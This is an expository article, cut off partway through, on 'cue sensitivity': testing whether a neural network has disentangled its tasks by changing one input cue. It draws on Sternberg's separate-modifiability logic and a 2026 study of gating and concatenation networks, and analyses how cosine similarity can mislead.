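# Cue sensitivity: changing one input cue to test whether a trained network has disentangled its task

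## What the test asks and the reasoning behind it

An artificial neural network can learn several related tasks by splitting them into parts and using the same part in every task that needs it, or by learning a separate solution for each task. Both kinds of network can answer every training question correctly, so researchers look at internal activity to tell them apart. One way is to change a single piece of the input, called a cue, hold the rest of the input fixed, and record which parts of the internal activity change. If only one part changes, researchers read this as a sign that the network has separated the task into components. Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) ran this test under the name "cue sensitivity" in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*. The reasoning behind the test is much older, and experimental psychologists have worked out in some detail the conditions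 under which it holds.

### Units, layers and cues

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation, which it computes by applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right outputs. For any one input, a layer with three units might hold the activations 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. That list is the layer's activation vector, also called its representation of the input.

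A sub-representation is some part of that list, such as a group of units or a whole layer. It can also be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of possible activations, and these directions need not line up with single units. For example, if two units both rise by 0.2, their sum changes but their difference does not, so the pair has moved along one direction and not along the other.

The running example is a small version of the task that Zhang and colleagues used. The network receives a red or blue shape, either a triangle or a circle, along with two cues. The first cue indicates whether to attend to colour or shape, and the second indicates whether to answer with the index or middle finger. Each finger can press left or right. Red and triangle call for a left press, while blue and circle call for a right press. For a red circle with the colour and index-finger cues, the correct output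 is a left press with the index finger. If only the first cue changes, the correct output becomes a right press with the same finger, and if only the second cue changes, it becomes a left press with the middle finger.

The network receives all of this as zeros and ones. Zhang and colleagues coded the colour cue as 1, 1, 0, 0 and the shape cue as 0, 0, 1, 1. The finger cue takes four more digits and the coloured shape another four. A researcher can therefore make a single-cue perturbation by flipping the first four digits and leaving the other eight unchanged, which is a cleaner change than most experiments on people allow.

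Two cues with two settings each make four tasks. A network might learn a separate solution for each task, such as "colour with index finger" or "colour with middle finger", which Zhang and colleagues call a conjunctive code. A compositional code has one component for the relevant feature and another for the responding finger, and combines them to perform each task. With four features and four fingers, it needs only eight components for sixteen tasks. The larger gain should be in performing pairings that were left out of training. A network trained on colour with the index finger and shape with the middle finger has learned everything it needs for colour with the middle finger, provided that it represents feature and finger separately. However, learning a new task can overwrite a shared component that an old task still depends on.

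*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of parts being reused across tasks. Two monkeys learned to judge the colour or shape of a stimulus and answer with an eye movement along one of two axes. One task paired shape with axis 1, another paired colour with axis 2, and a third paired colour with axis 1, so the third combined the second task's judgement with the first task's response. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that reads a variable off neural activity, to recover the colour category during the colour–axis 2 task. In recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex, it also recovered colour during the colour–axis 1 task. A classifier for response direction trained on the shape task also worked on the colour–axis 1 task. The tasks therefore shared subspaces for colour and response in that region.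 In other regions the colour signal was more specific to each task, and in every region single neurons responded to several variables at once. The monkeys had no cue for which task they were doing and had to learn it from their rewards, so the study examined reuse across tasks but did not test the effect of changing a single cue.

### The two-by-two test

Part A is the part of the network that should carry the attended feature, and part B is the part that should carry the finger. The test uses two manipulations and examines both parts under each, which gives four combinations.

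| Cue that changes | Part A (which feature) | Part B (which finger) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour/shape cue | changes | stays the same |
| Finger cue | stays the same | changes |

This pattern counts as success. In the field's terms, part A has high cue sensitivity to the first cue and is invariant to the second, and part B is the reverse. Each of the four cells can be "changes" or "stays the same", so there are sixteen possible results. Only two are successes: the one above and its mirror image, in which the researcher has only swapped the labels A and B. The other fourteen fall into six kinds, counting mirror images as the same kind.

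| Colour/shape cue changes | Finger cue changes | What the result may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A and B | Both parts carry both cues, in a mixed code |
| A | A and B | Separation in one direction only: finger information also reaches A |
| A | A | One part responds to everything, the other to nothing |
| A and B | neither | The finger cue has no effect in the places inspected |
| A | neither | B may be unable to change, or the finger cue may act elsewhere |
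| neither | neither | Both parts ignore the cues, or the measurement cannot detect the change |

In practice, results are a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues filled the cells with the cosine similarity between activation vectors before and after the change, so a high score in their figures means low cue sensitivity. Researchers still have to decide how small a change must be to count as no change.

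The cells that should show no change provide most of the information, and they are also the hardest to establish. In the running example, the finger cue always alters the correct output, and the colour/shape cue alters it for half of the stimuli (the red circle and the blue triangle). A network that performs the tasks correctly must therefore change somewhere when either cue changes, if only in its last layer, so we learn little from finding a part that responds to a cue.

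### Separate modifiability

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone could read a network's activations. They wanted to divide a mental process into parts using only reaction times, error rates and, later, brain recordings. Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, stated the reasoning most fully. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) calls two parts of a process, A and B, modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can change without the other. The evidence comes from varying factors, which are anything the experimenter can change, such as the brightness of a light. Two factors, F and G, have selective influence if F changes A but not B, and G changes B but not A. In the running example, F is the colour/shape cue and G is the finger cue.

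One reason to expect modules comes from engineering. Sternberg (2011), in *Modular processes in mind and brain*, cites the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1976 that a large computation should consist of nearly independent pieces. Otherwise, a small improvement in one place forces compensating changes in many others, which makes the whole very hard to improve, whether by design or by evolution. This is a reason to look for modules, but it isn't evidence that a particular system has them.

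The demonstration needs four findings, one for each cell of the table. Write M_A and M_B for the measurements taken of the two parts:

1. F changes M_A.
2. F does not change M_B.
3. G changes M_B.
4. G does not change M_A.

The first two findings show one measure changing while the other stays the same, but M_B might be a measure that nothing changes. Sternberg points out that a factor could alter how a process works without altering how long it takes, so a measure of duration would miss the change. The third finding shows that M_B can change. The fourth is needed to show that B can change without A, and it depends on the third, because otherwise G might simply be too weak to change anything. Together, the four findings show that both factors are strong enough to have an effect and that both measures are sensitive enough to register it.

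Double dissociation is a closely related argument from neuropsychology, in which damage to part A impairs only function A and damage to part B impairs only function B. Researchers now apply it to artificial networks as well. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes setting to zero the subspace that carries motion information and measuring the effect on motion and colour decisions, then doing the same with the colour subspace. Separate modifiability has the same crossed pattern, but it tests whether the parts change independently while the system is intact and working, rather than what fails when one of them is missing.

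### Pure measures

Sternberg distinguishes a process from its measurement. A pure measure reflects changes in only one process. A composite measure, such as total reaction time, combines contributions from several processes, so using it requires a further assumption about how they combine.

A study of rats by Seth Roberts (1981), which Sternberg reanalysed, shows two measures that appear to be pure. The rats had learned that a lever press would bring food once a fixed time had passed after a signal. On trials without food, their rate of pressing peaked near the expected time and then fell. Moving the food from 20 to 40 seconds after the signal shifted the peak by 20 seconds and left its height almost unchanged (a difference of 1.3 presses per minute, with a standard error of 2.5). Raising the share of trials with food from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the height by 42 presses per minute and shifted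 the peak by only about one second. Although both measures come from the same curve, the time of the peak appears to depend on the animal's clock and the height on its readiness to respond.

Purity is a hypothesis too, and the experiment tests it together with the hypothesis that the parts are modules. If all four findings match the predictions, both hypotheses gain support. If any does not, the parts may not be modules, or there may be a problem with the measures or the choice of factors, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

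Signal-detection theory divides a judgement such as "was that the brighter light?" into a sensory process and a decision process. It measures the first by discriminability, or how well an observer tells the lights apart, and the second by the observer's bias toward one answer. Experimenters had usually tried to shift the bias by changing the payoffs for right and wrong answers. Payoffs did not affect discriminability, but changing the lights also changed the bias measure, so one of the four combinations of manipulation and measure repeatedly gave the wrong result. McCarthy and Davison (1984), working with six pigeons, instead controlled how the rewards obtained were divided between the two responses. The bias then stayed nearly constant while discriminability ranged from zero to a high level. A later study of the same kind found a somewhat larger drift, so the separation is approximate, but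 much of the earlier failure seems to have come from the manipulation. A mixed pattern in a cue-sensitivity table could likewise come from the manipulation, so it does not by itself show that the network has a mixed code.

### The experiment of Osman and colleagues

Osman and colleagues (1992) provide the example closest in form to the cue test, using recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. On each trial, a letter or a digit appeared on the left or the right. Its position indicated which hand should respond, and its category indicated whether to respond at all. Participants were to respond to letters but not to digits. The stimulus carried two pieces of information for two decisions, much as the two cues do in the running example.

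The motor cortex on each side of the brain controls the opposite hand, so the voltages over the two sides begin to differ once a person has selected a hand. The first measure, the time from the stimulus to the start of this difference, marks this selection. On trials where the person should withhold the response, the difference begins to build up and then dies away. The second measure, the time at which the curves for "respond" and "withhold" trials diverge, marks the decision whether to respond.

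Two experiments, with six people in each, varied one factor apiece. The first made letters and digits easy or hard to tell apart. The second varied the rule linking position to hand, so that people responded either with the hand on the same side as the stimulus or with the opposite hand. Sternberg gives the effects in milliseconds, with standard errors:

| Factor | Time to select a hand | Time to decide whether to respond |
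| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-side or opposite-side rule | 121 ± 17 | 3.3 ± 8.8 |
| Letters and digits easy or hard to tell apart | 2.5 ± 5.0 | 43 ± 14 |

The large numbers lie on one diagonal and the small ones on the other, which is the success pattern. The two processes also probably run side by side. If the choice of hand had to finish before the decision whether to respond could begin, a delay of 121 ms in the choice should have delayed the decision by about as much, but the decision shifted by only about 3 ms.

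Neither of the two small effects, 2.5 ms and 3.3 ms, differs significantly from zero, but with six people and this much variation, that is weak evidence of no effect. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, calculates that the 95% confidence interval for the 2.5 ms effect reaches 15 ms and that the experiment would have missed any effect smaller than about 13 ms. The same arithmetic gives the 3.3 ms effect an upper limit near 26 ms, which is small beside 121 ms but more than half of the 43 ms effect in the same column. The selective pattern still holds, because in both experiments the factor's effect on one measure was reliably larger than its effect on the other. The data therefore support "much less influence", but showing strict invariance would take more precise measurements.

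An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect, so a small or noisy experiment will almost always seem to show invariance, whether or not it exists. Sternberg calls it a common error to deny an effect merely because it was not statistically significant. Researchers should at least report a confidence interval. An equivalence test goes further. The researcher chooses in advance a range around zero that is small enough to ignore, and may claim invariance only if the data rule out an effect outside that range.

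A network with no built-in randomness returns the same activations each time it receives the same input, and a researcher can run thousands of inputs through it and retrain it from scratch dozens of times. Measurements can therefore be so precise that almost any part of the network will show some change, however slight, and a significance test will reject invariance nearly everywhere. Whether a part counts as invariant then depends on whether its change falls within the equivalence range. The researcher has to justify that range, for instance by showing that changes of that size make no difference to the output.

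### When one part feeds another

The two processes in the Osman experiment seem to have run in parallel, but layers in a network mostly run in series, which complicates the test. If a change in A causes a change in M_B, then every factor that influences A will also change M_B, and M_B cannot show that A and B are separate. For example, part A might work out "left" or "right" for a red circle and pass the result to part B, which assigns it to a finger. Switching the first cue from colour to shape turns "left" into "right". The activations in part B will change because its input changed, even though it still assigns fingers in the same way. In such cases, Sternberg advises looking for a measure that depends on what the second process does but not on the material it works on. A raw activation vector usually reflects both the process and its material.

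A test can also suggest separate modules in places that perform the same operation. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a reply to Sternberg, accepts selective effects of two factors on two measures as strong evidence for more than one module, provided that the null effects are real and each measure is monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the activity behind it increases. In a system of connected parts, however, the two places measured may differ only because earlier parts send them different inputs. The effects then show that separate modules exist somewhere at or upstream of those places, but not where. Recording from the earlier parts as well can locate the modules if signals flow one way. This is easy in an artificial network, since every layer can be inspected. Where later parts also send signals back to earlier ones, Henson argues, even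 complete recordings may fail to locate the modules.

### What the inference assumes

The argument goes from "only this part changed" to "the network has disentangled its task", meaning that separate parts carry separate factors, and then to an expectation about new tasks. It depends on five premises.

1. The score registers the change. If a part can change in a way that leaves the score where it was, an apparently invariant cell may be an insensitive measurement, like a duration that stays constant while the process behind it alters.

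2. The researcher inspects the right parts. Every unit in a layer may respond to both cues while two subspaces of that layer keep them apart. A comparison of whole layers can miss such a separation.

3. Only one cue changed. Flipping four input digits is clean at the input, but for a red circle it also reverses the correct press from left to right. A part that changes may be following the answer and not the cue.

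4. The network uses what changed. Sternberg makes the same point about brain recordings: activity that varies with the task need not be activity that the task requires. A part could respond to the finger cue in every trial and have no influence on which finger the network selects.

5. Separation helps on new tasks. A network might represent "colour" and "middle finger" in different places and still give the wrong output the first time the two occur together, because nothing in its training taught the later layers to combine them.

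## The 2026 experiment that used cue sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues studied what lets a network reuse old knowledge in new tasks without forgetting the old ones. They measured generalization, which is success on tasks the network has never trained on, and stability, which is continued success on old tasks after the network has learned new ones. Most of the experiment concerns how both depend on the network's design and the choice of training tasks. Some designs did better than others, and the researchers used cue sensitivity to look inside the networks and test whether the better ones had split their tasks into parts, which might explain the difference. *Leveraging Multi-task Structure for Cognitive Flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2025) had already reported accuracies for the same tasks and designs, but without this analysis.

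### Tasks and training

The researchers call their task space Multi-n. It has n sensory cues, each of which specifies a feature to attend to, and n motor cues, each of which specifies a finger to answer with. Each pairing of a sensory cue with a motor cue is a task, so there are n² tasks. Each feature has two possible values and each finger has two possible presses, so there are 2ⁿ stimuli and 2n possible responses. The running example is Multi-2, where n = 2.

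| | Multi-2 | Multi-3 | Multi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Stimuli | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Digits in the input | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Possible responses | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

The rule linking a feature to a direction is the same for every finger, so the correct response in an untrained task can be worked out from components that appeared in training.

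The researchers first trained each network on a set of tasks called the first regime. For the generalization test, they froze its weights and tested it, without feedback, on a second regime of new tasks. They then trained the network on the second regime and, for the stability test, retested it on the first, again without feedback. Each task supplied 5,000 trials, shuffled with those of the other tasks in its regime, and training stopped once accuracy had stayed at 100% for four passes through the data. In each condition, the researchers trained 70 networks from different random starting weights and kept the first 50 that exceeded 99% accuracy. All the designs learned both regimes almost perfectly, so training accuracy did not distinguish them.

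Richness is the share of all tasks that the first regime contains. In Multi-4, a poor environment has 4 of the 16 tasks, a middle one has 8 and a rich one has 12. Every cue appears at least once in every environment, because a network trained without the colour cue, for example, would be unlikely to follow it.

This has a consequence for the poor environment that matters later. Four tasks can cover four sensory and four motor cues only if each cue appears exactly once, so each sensory cue always comes with the same motor cue. If colour always comes with the index finger and shape with the middle finger, then the finger cue alone is enough to work out the whole task, and so is the colour/shape cue. A network can reach 100% while ignoring either one. In the rich environment each cue appears in three tasks on average, with a different partner each time, and the network has to use both. (It also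 gets three times as many trials per pass through the data, so richness is not the only thing that differs.)

In the smallest environments, the cues always came in fixed pairs during training. After training on colour with the index finger and shape with the middle finger in Multi-2, none of the designs could perform the two remaining tasks. Every design had an accuracy of between 23% and 26% on new tasks, both in Multi-2 and in the poor version of Multi-3, which trains three of the nine tasks.

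An accuracy of 25% in Multi-2 could come from guessing or from relying on one cue. Suppose the cues are colour and middle finger. A network that relies only on the finger cue will use the right finger but judge the shape, so it will be correct for half of the stimuli. A network that relies only on the colour cue will use the wrong finger every time, so it will never be correct. An even mixture of the two averages 25%, both in Multi-2 and in Multi-3, where guessing would give only 16.7%. Reliance on one cue therefore fits the scores better than guessing does, though accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

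### The three kinds of network

The baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Cues and stimulus enter together at the bottom. *Feature-wise transformations*, a 2018 survey of ways to feed side information into a network, points out a weakness of this arrangement. If the network needs the side information in a later layer, it has to carry that information through many layers to get it there. The survey's example is image generation, but the finger cue is a similar case, since it matters mainly when the network picks a response.

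The other two designs process the cues in a separate pathway, which feeds into the stimulus pathway at two points. Zhang and colleagues call these points attention layers, although the operation is simpler than the attention used in large language models. In a gating model, the cue pathway multiplies activations in the stimulus pathway, so it can keep a feature by multiplying it by 1 or remove it by multiplying it by 0. In a concatenation model, the cue pathway appends its activations to those of the stimulus pathway, and the next layer processes the combined list.

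Appending is the weaker operation of the two. If x is the list of stimulus activations and z the list from the cue pathway, the next layer computes a weighted sum over both, and this sum splits into two parts:

W[x, z] = Wₓx + W_z z

The second part depends only on the cues, so concatenation amounts to adding a cue-dependent constant to each unit, as *Feature-wise transformations* explains. The constant cannot remove a red circle's shape from the input, but it can push a unit so far up or down that the unit stops responding to shape. This is possible because the networks use a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and near 1. It works only with the right weights, whereas a gate can block the shape simply by closing.

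Each design came in two versions. MLP_2 has one more hidden layer (a layer between input and output) than MLP_1. Gate_1 and Concat_1 pass the signal through a bottleneck of only two units before the second attention layer, which Gate_2 and Concat_2 omit. The researchers expected the bottleneck to encourage simpler internal codes, but it did not improve generalization or stability. The cue-sensitivity results are for MLP_2, Gate_2 and Concat_2.

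Size does not seem to explain the differences between these three networks. For Multi-4, the researchers list 56 for MLP_2 and 36 for each of the two attention models. They label these figures as numbers of weights, but connecting 24 inputs to just three units would already take 72 weights, so the figures are probably counts of units.

### One trial through a gating model

Take the red circle from the running example, with the colour and index-finger cues. Its stimulus code is 1, 0, 0, 1, where the first two digits stand for red and blue and the last two for triangle and circle.

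The cues go into a layer called Dense1, which computes weighted sums of the cue digits. The network splits the output of Dense1 into two halves, A and B. Half A controls the first gate and half B the second.

Suppose training has given A the values 1, 1, 0, 0 for the colour cue. The first gate multiplies the stimulus by A, digit by digit, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0. This keeps red and removes the circle. The two would otherwise conflict, because red signals a left press and the circle signals a right one.

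Two further layers, Dense2 and Dense3, process the stimulus after this filtering. In an ideal solution, the stimulus pathway would now carry "left" for both fingers, written as 1, 0, 1, 0 with the responses in the order index-left, index-right, middle-left, middle-right. If B is 1, 1, 0, 0 for the index finger, the second gate turns the stimulus signal into 1, 0, 0, 0, and the output layer selects a left press with the index finger.

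If the cue is shape instead of colour, A becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and B stays the same, so the first gate passes the circle and removes red, and the answer becomes a right press. If the colour cue stays and the middle finger replaces the index finger, only B changes, and the left press is made with the middle finger.

Real gates take values between 0 and 1, and a trained network may find a messier solution than this one. But the first half of this solution is easy to find, because the colour cue's code (1, 1, 0, 0) is the filter that the first gate needs, so A only has to copy the sensory cue.

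The training does not require A to handle the feature and B the finger. Dense1 receives both cues, and every unit in either half can draw on both, so a network could send each gate a mixture of the two. The researchers left this open on purpose to see whether a division of labour would develop, although the design favours one because A and B act at different stages.

### How the measurement works

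The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a trained task and an untrained task that differ in exactly one cue. If colour with the index finger is a trained task, shape with the index finger could be its untrained partner.
2. Present the same set of stimuli under both tasks, so that only the digits of one cue differ.
3. Record the activation vector of every hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues did this 30 times for each combination of stimulus and cues and took the average, to reduce noise.
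4. Average the vectors over the stimuli. This leaves one mean vector for each layer and task.
5. Take the cosine between the two mean vectors of a layer.
6. Average the cosines over all suitable pairs of tasks, keeping changes of the sensory cue apart from changes of the motor cue, and then over 50 trained networks.

For a layer L and two tasks T₁ and T₂, the score is

Sens(L; T₁, T₂) = cos(h(T₁, L), h(T₂, L))

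where h(T, L) is the mean activation vector of layer L during task T. The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The name "Sens" is misleading because the score is high when the layer is insensitive to the cue. In the ideal gating model above, switching the cue from colour to shape changes half A from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 1. No position is 1 in both vectors, so the score is 0, even though A is maximally sensitive to the cue. Half B does not change, so it scores 1. From here on, "similarity score" refers to this cosine.

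Two choices in this procedure affect what the scores mean. The averaging in step 4 comes before the comparison, so changes in opposite directions for different stimuli can cancel out. Also, one task in each pair is untrained, so the network may be getting it wrong. In a rich environment the network can often perform both tasks, while in a poor one it can usually perform only one. This could account for part of any difference in scores between environments.

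### What changed inside the networks

Zhang and colleagues present the cosines in plots and describe the patterns in words. For the middle and rich environments, their descriptions come to this:

| Part of the network | When the sensory cue changes | When the motor cue changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP_2, all layers | low to moderate change | more change, spread over the layers |
| Gate_2, half A | clear change | little change |
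| Gate_2, half B | little change | clear change |
| Gate_2, Dense2 and Dense3 | little change | little change |
| Concat_2, half A | change, but weaker than in Gate_2 | little change |
| Concat_2, half B | little change | clear change |
| Concat_2, later layers | little change | little change |

The rows for halves A and B of Gate_2 together show the success pattern of the two-by-two test. Concat_2 shows the same pattern more weakly, and only half A's response to the sensory cue falls short.

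The pattern is missing in the poor environment, where both attention models show only weak changes scattered over their layers. This suggests that the wiring of Gate_2 alone does not produce the division between A and B. The wiring is the same in all three Multi-4 environments, so the division should otherwise appear after poor training too. The choice of tasks may also explain the difference, because keeping the sensory and motor cues apart doesn't help a network when each sensory cue always comes with the same motor cue.

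MLP_2 has no layer that changes with one cue and stays the same with the other. As richness increases, it becomes more sensitive to the motor cue, but the change is not confined to any one layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensory and motor information remain "largely entangled" throughout the network.

However, MLP_2's low response to the sensory cue is odd. In the middle and rich environments, the network could not have reached nearly 100% on its training tasks without using that cue. Everything in an MLP passes through every layer, so the cue must change each layer's activity for at least some stimuli. A high similarity score in these layers must therefore mean that the effect is small by this measure or was averaged out. A score for a whole layer can also miss separate subspaces, so the evidence for entanglement is weaker than the evidence for separation in Gate_2.

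A similar caution applies to the later layers of the attention models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks extract the cue information early and pass it on in a more stable form. The later layers would then hold the part of the task that stays the same whichever feature and finger are involved. That may be right, but a layer that carries the answer has to change when the cue switches the correct response to a red circle from left to right. Left and right answers are equally common under both cues, so an average over all stimuli could hide that change.

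### Accuracy by richness

If the attention models are better because of separation, they should do best in the environments where separation appears. These are the Multi-4 accuracies in per cent:

| First regime | New tasks, MLP_2 | New tasks, attention models | Old tasks, MLP_2 | Old tasks, attention models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor (4 tasks) | plotted only | plotted only | 57.85 | 64.37–73.22 |
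| Middle (8 tasks) | 43.65 | 54.00–81.12 | 71.26 | 85.27–93.07 |
| Rich (12 tasks) | 65.97 | 76.19–94.97 | 87.93 | 95.64–98.14 |

Accuracy rises with richness for every design, and the attention models are the most accurate at every level. MLP_2's accuracy of 43.65% is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. But a network that always used the correct finger and chose left or right at random would get 50%, so MLP_2 must often have used the wrong finger. In the middle environment, accuracy varied little between tasks, so the averages there are representative of the individual tasks.

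Results in Multi-3 were similar. With six of its nine tasks in the first regime, MLP_2 reached 49.20% on new tasks, and the attention models reached between 66.33% and 94.68%. The exception was Concat_2 in Multi-2. After learning the second regime, it fell to 50.19% accuracy on the old tasks, while Gate_2 kept 88.50% and MLP_2 kept 67.76%. Giving the cues their own pathway evidently does not protect old tasks in every setting. Zhang and colleagues call the MLP_2 and Concat_2 results "comparable", although they differ by more than 17 points.

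Gating's lead over concatenation is also less certain than the 2026 figures suggest. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that all their attention models performed similarly and that Concat_2 reached 100% in the rich Multi-4 environment. In 2026, no attention model exceeded 95% on new tasks there, and gating clearly outperformed concatenation in most comparisons. This may be partly because the earlier networks trained for a fixed number of trials, while the later ones stopped once they had been perfect for four passes. If so, the weaker separation in Concat_2 might also depend on how long the network trains. The 2025 work can't settle this because it has no similarity scores.

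### The inference to disentanglement

Zhang and colleagues use cue sensitivity as "an operational measure of disentanglement", a stand-in for a property they cannot observe directly. When one cue changes, the network may update only the matching sub-representation and leave the other cue's representation and the shared task structure largely intact. They take this to suggest that the network has decomposed the task into separable components. They also draw a conclusion about attention from this pattern, since they would expect a local change if the network selects and uses the relevant component without reorganising everything it represents.

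They then argue that the attention models generalize better and forget less because their representations keep the cues apart, and that richer training strengthens this separation by showing each component in more combinations. The order of the three networks fits this explanation, since Gate_2 has the clearest separation and usually the highest accuracy, Concat_2 comes next and MLP_2 is last. But three networks are a small sample, and they differ in more than their similarity scores. For example, a gate can remove an irrelevant feature before it reaches the later layers, which could improve accuracy directly.

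The poor environment is a problem for the explanation because the attention models have no clear separation there, yet in Multi-4 they already do better than MLP_2 on both new and old tasks. They lead by about 7 to 15 points on old tasks, compared with 14 to 22 in the middle environment, where the separation is clear. So separation may add to the advantage, but at least part of it was there without clear separation.

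Zhang and colleagues' similarity scores hardly depended on whether the training tasks were linked through shared cues, although accuracy on new tasks depended on it strongly. They do not claim that separation is enough for generalization. In support, they cite *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021), in which models given perfectly disentangled representations as input still did not achieve the harder forms of generalization. Among the limitations of their own study, Zhang and colleagues list that the tasks were simple and the test was narrow. They write that their invariance analyses "capture only one aspect of internal structure" and do not fully explain how a network reuses its representations as it learns.

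## What the similarity score can and cannot register

If the cosine between a layer's activity before and after a cue change is 0.2, the activity has clearly changed. A cosine of 0.98 is harder to interpret, because the activity may have stayed nearly the same or may have changed in a way that hardly affects the cosine.

The worked examples that follow use invented numbers. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements from any network.

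### Averaging before comparing

Suppose a layer has two units that carry the direction signalled by the attended feature. Their activations are (x, 1 − x), where x is 1 for left and 0 for right. Switching the first cue from colour to shape has this effect:

| Stimulus | Colour cue | Shape cue | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red triangle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
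| Blue triangle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

For the red circle and the blue triangle, where colour and shape disagree, the vectors before and after the cue change are at right angles. Their cosine is 0, the lowest possible when activations are never negative. The mean of the four cosines is 0.5. But if the researcher averages the vectors over the stimuli first, the result is (0.5, 0.5) under both cues, and the cosine is 1. The layer then appears not to respond to the cue, even though the cue controls it.

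It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues averaged before or after computing similarity. Their formula compares mean activation vectors, which puts the averaging first, and the six steps given earlier follow the formula. But they then say they averaged the resulting scores "across stimuli and cue pairs", which makes sense only if each stimulus had its own score.

This matters most for the high scores in the later layers of the attention models. If Zhang and colleagues averaged first, a layer like the one in the table would score just as high even though its activity for half the stimuli reversed whenever the sensory cue changed. The high scores for the motor cue are less surprising, because Dense2 comes before the second gate and the finger cue can reach it only through half A, which hardly responds to that cue.

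Averaging also affects the two cues unequally. In a layer with one unit for each of the four responses in Multi-2, the activity averaged over the stimuli is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for the index finger and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for the middle finger, whichever feature is relevant. The score is therefore 1 when the sensory cue changes and 0 when the motor cue changes. Comparing stimulus by stimulus only narrows the gap, to 0.5 and 0. Any layer whose activity resembles the answer will tend to look more sensitive to the motor cue. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in MLP_2, but it may come from the layout of the responses and be weak evidence of how the network handles the cues.

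The order of averaging makes no difference for halves A and B of the attention models. Both belong to Dense1, which receives only the cues, so their activity is the same for every stimulus. This objection therefore does not apply to the success pattern in Gate_2.

Statisticians have a standard way to separate an average effect from one that depends on other factors. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, applied it to image classifiers. They altered images in several ways at once and calculated how much of the variance in each unit's activity came from each alteration. For a unit with activation h and a cue c, the two measures, called Sobol indices, are

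first-order index = V[E(h | c)] / V(h)

total index = E[V(h | everything except c)] / V(h)

where E is an average and V a variance. The first-order index measures how far the unit's average activity moves when the cue changes. The total index measures how much the activity varies with the cue while everything else stays fixed, so it also counts effects that differ from one stimulus to another.

In the table, the first unit has a variance of 0.25. Its average is 0.5 under both cues, so its first-order index is 0. Changing the cue moves the unit between 0 and 1 for two of the four stimuli and has no effect on it for the other two. The variance caused by the cue therefore averages 0.125 across the stimuli, which gives a total index of 0.5. A cosine between averaged vectors misses the same effects as the first-order index.

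### A shared offset

Now take a layer of ten sigmoid units. Nine stay at 0.5 when the cue changes, and the tenth goes from 0.1 to 0.9, most of the range available to it. The cosine is

(9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9) / √(2.26 × 3.06) ≈ 0.89

Suppose changing the cue moves one of a hundred units from 0.1 to 0.9 while the other ninety-nine stay at 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two activation vectors is about 0.99, because the constant units make both vectors long and point them in nearly the same direction. If the researcher first subtracts 0.5 from every unit, the constant units become zero. The remaining unit goes from −0.4 to 0.4, and the cosine is −1.

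That −1 is misleading too, because the 0.5 subtracted here is also the average of the two vectors being compared, and subtracting the average of two vectors always leaves them pointing in opposite directions. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 would also give −1. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) describe the same effect in brain imaging in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, where subtracting the mean of two conditions always makes them perfectly anti-correlated.

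The layers that Zhang and colleagues studied are closer in size to the ten-unit example. If the figure of 36 that they list for Gate_2 counts hidden units, its three hidden layers have about a dozen each. All of these units are sigmoids, so their activations are always positive. The researchers report similar results with other functions, such as ReLU, but ReLU activations are never negative either, so they can't balance the positive ones.

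An offset of this kind is present before training starts. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fed random inputs into untrained networks with 512 units per layer. After two sigmoid layers, the average cosine between the responses to unrelated inputs was 0.99. Networks without a non-linear function showed little of this effect. They also proved that a wide, random ReLU layer will, with high probability, increase the cosine between two vectors unless it is already very high. Training can partly reverse this. The average cosine was 0.99 in an untrained ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and 0.56 in a trained one.

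Depth alone could therefore explain part of the high scores in the later layers of the attention models. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for untrained networks, so it is hard to know how much. Their networks are also far smaller than those of Liang and colleagues and may behave less regularly.

A rough calculation gives the cosine for Dense1 before training. In Multi-4 this layer receives sixteen cue digits, four of which are 1. Suppose it has sixteen units. The researchers drew the initial weights at random around zero, with a spread based on the layer's size (Xavier initialization), so a typical activation would be about 0.12 away from 0.5. Each unit depends equally on both cues, so the layer mixes them completely, yet the expected cosine is about 0.97 when either cue changes.

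Scores near 0.97 for both cues would be normal in a network that has learned nothing about them. The clear drops in half A for the sensory cue and in half B for the motor cue presumably lower the score well below that level, but the weak, scattered changes in the poor environment may not.

### Cosine similarity in larger networks

Researchers have measured how far offsets and dominant units affect the cosine in practice, mostly in language models. These models are much larger than the networks in the cue experiment, but the formula is the same. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension (each unit of the layer). Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to work out how much each dimension contributes:

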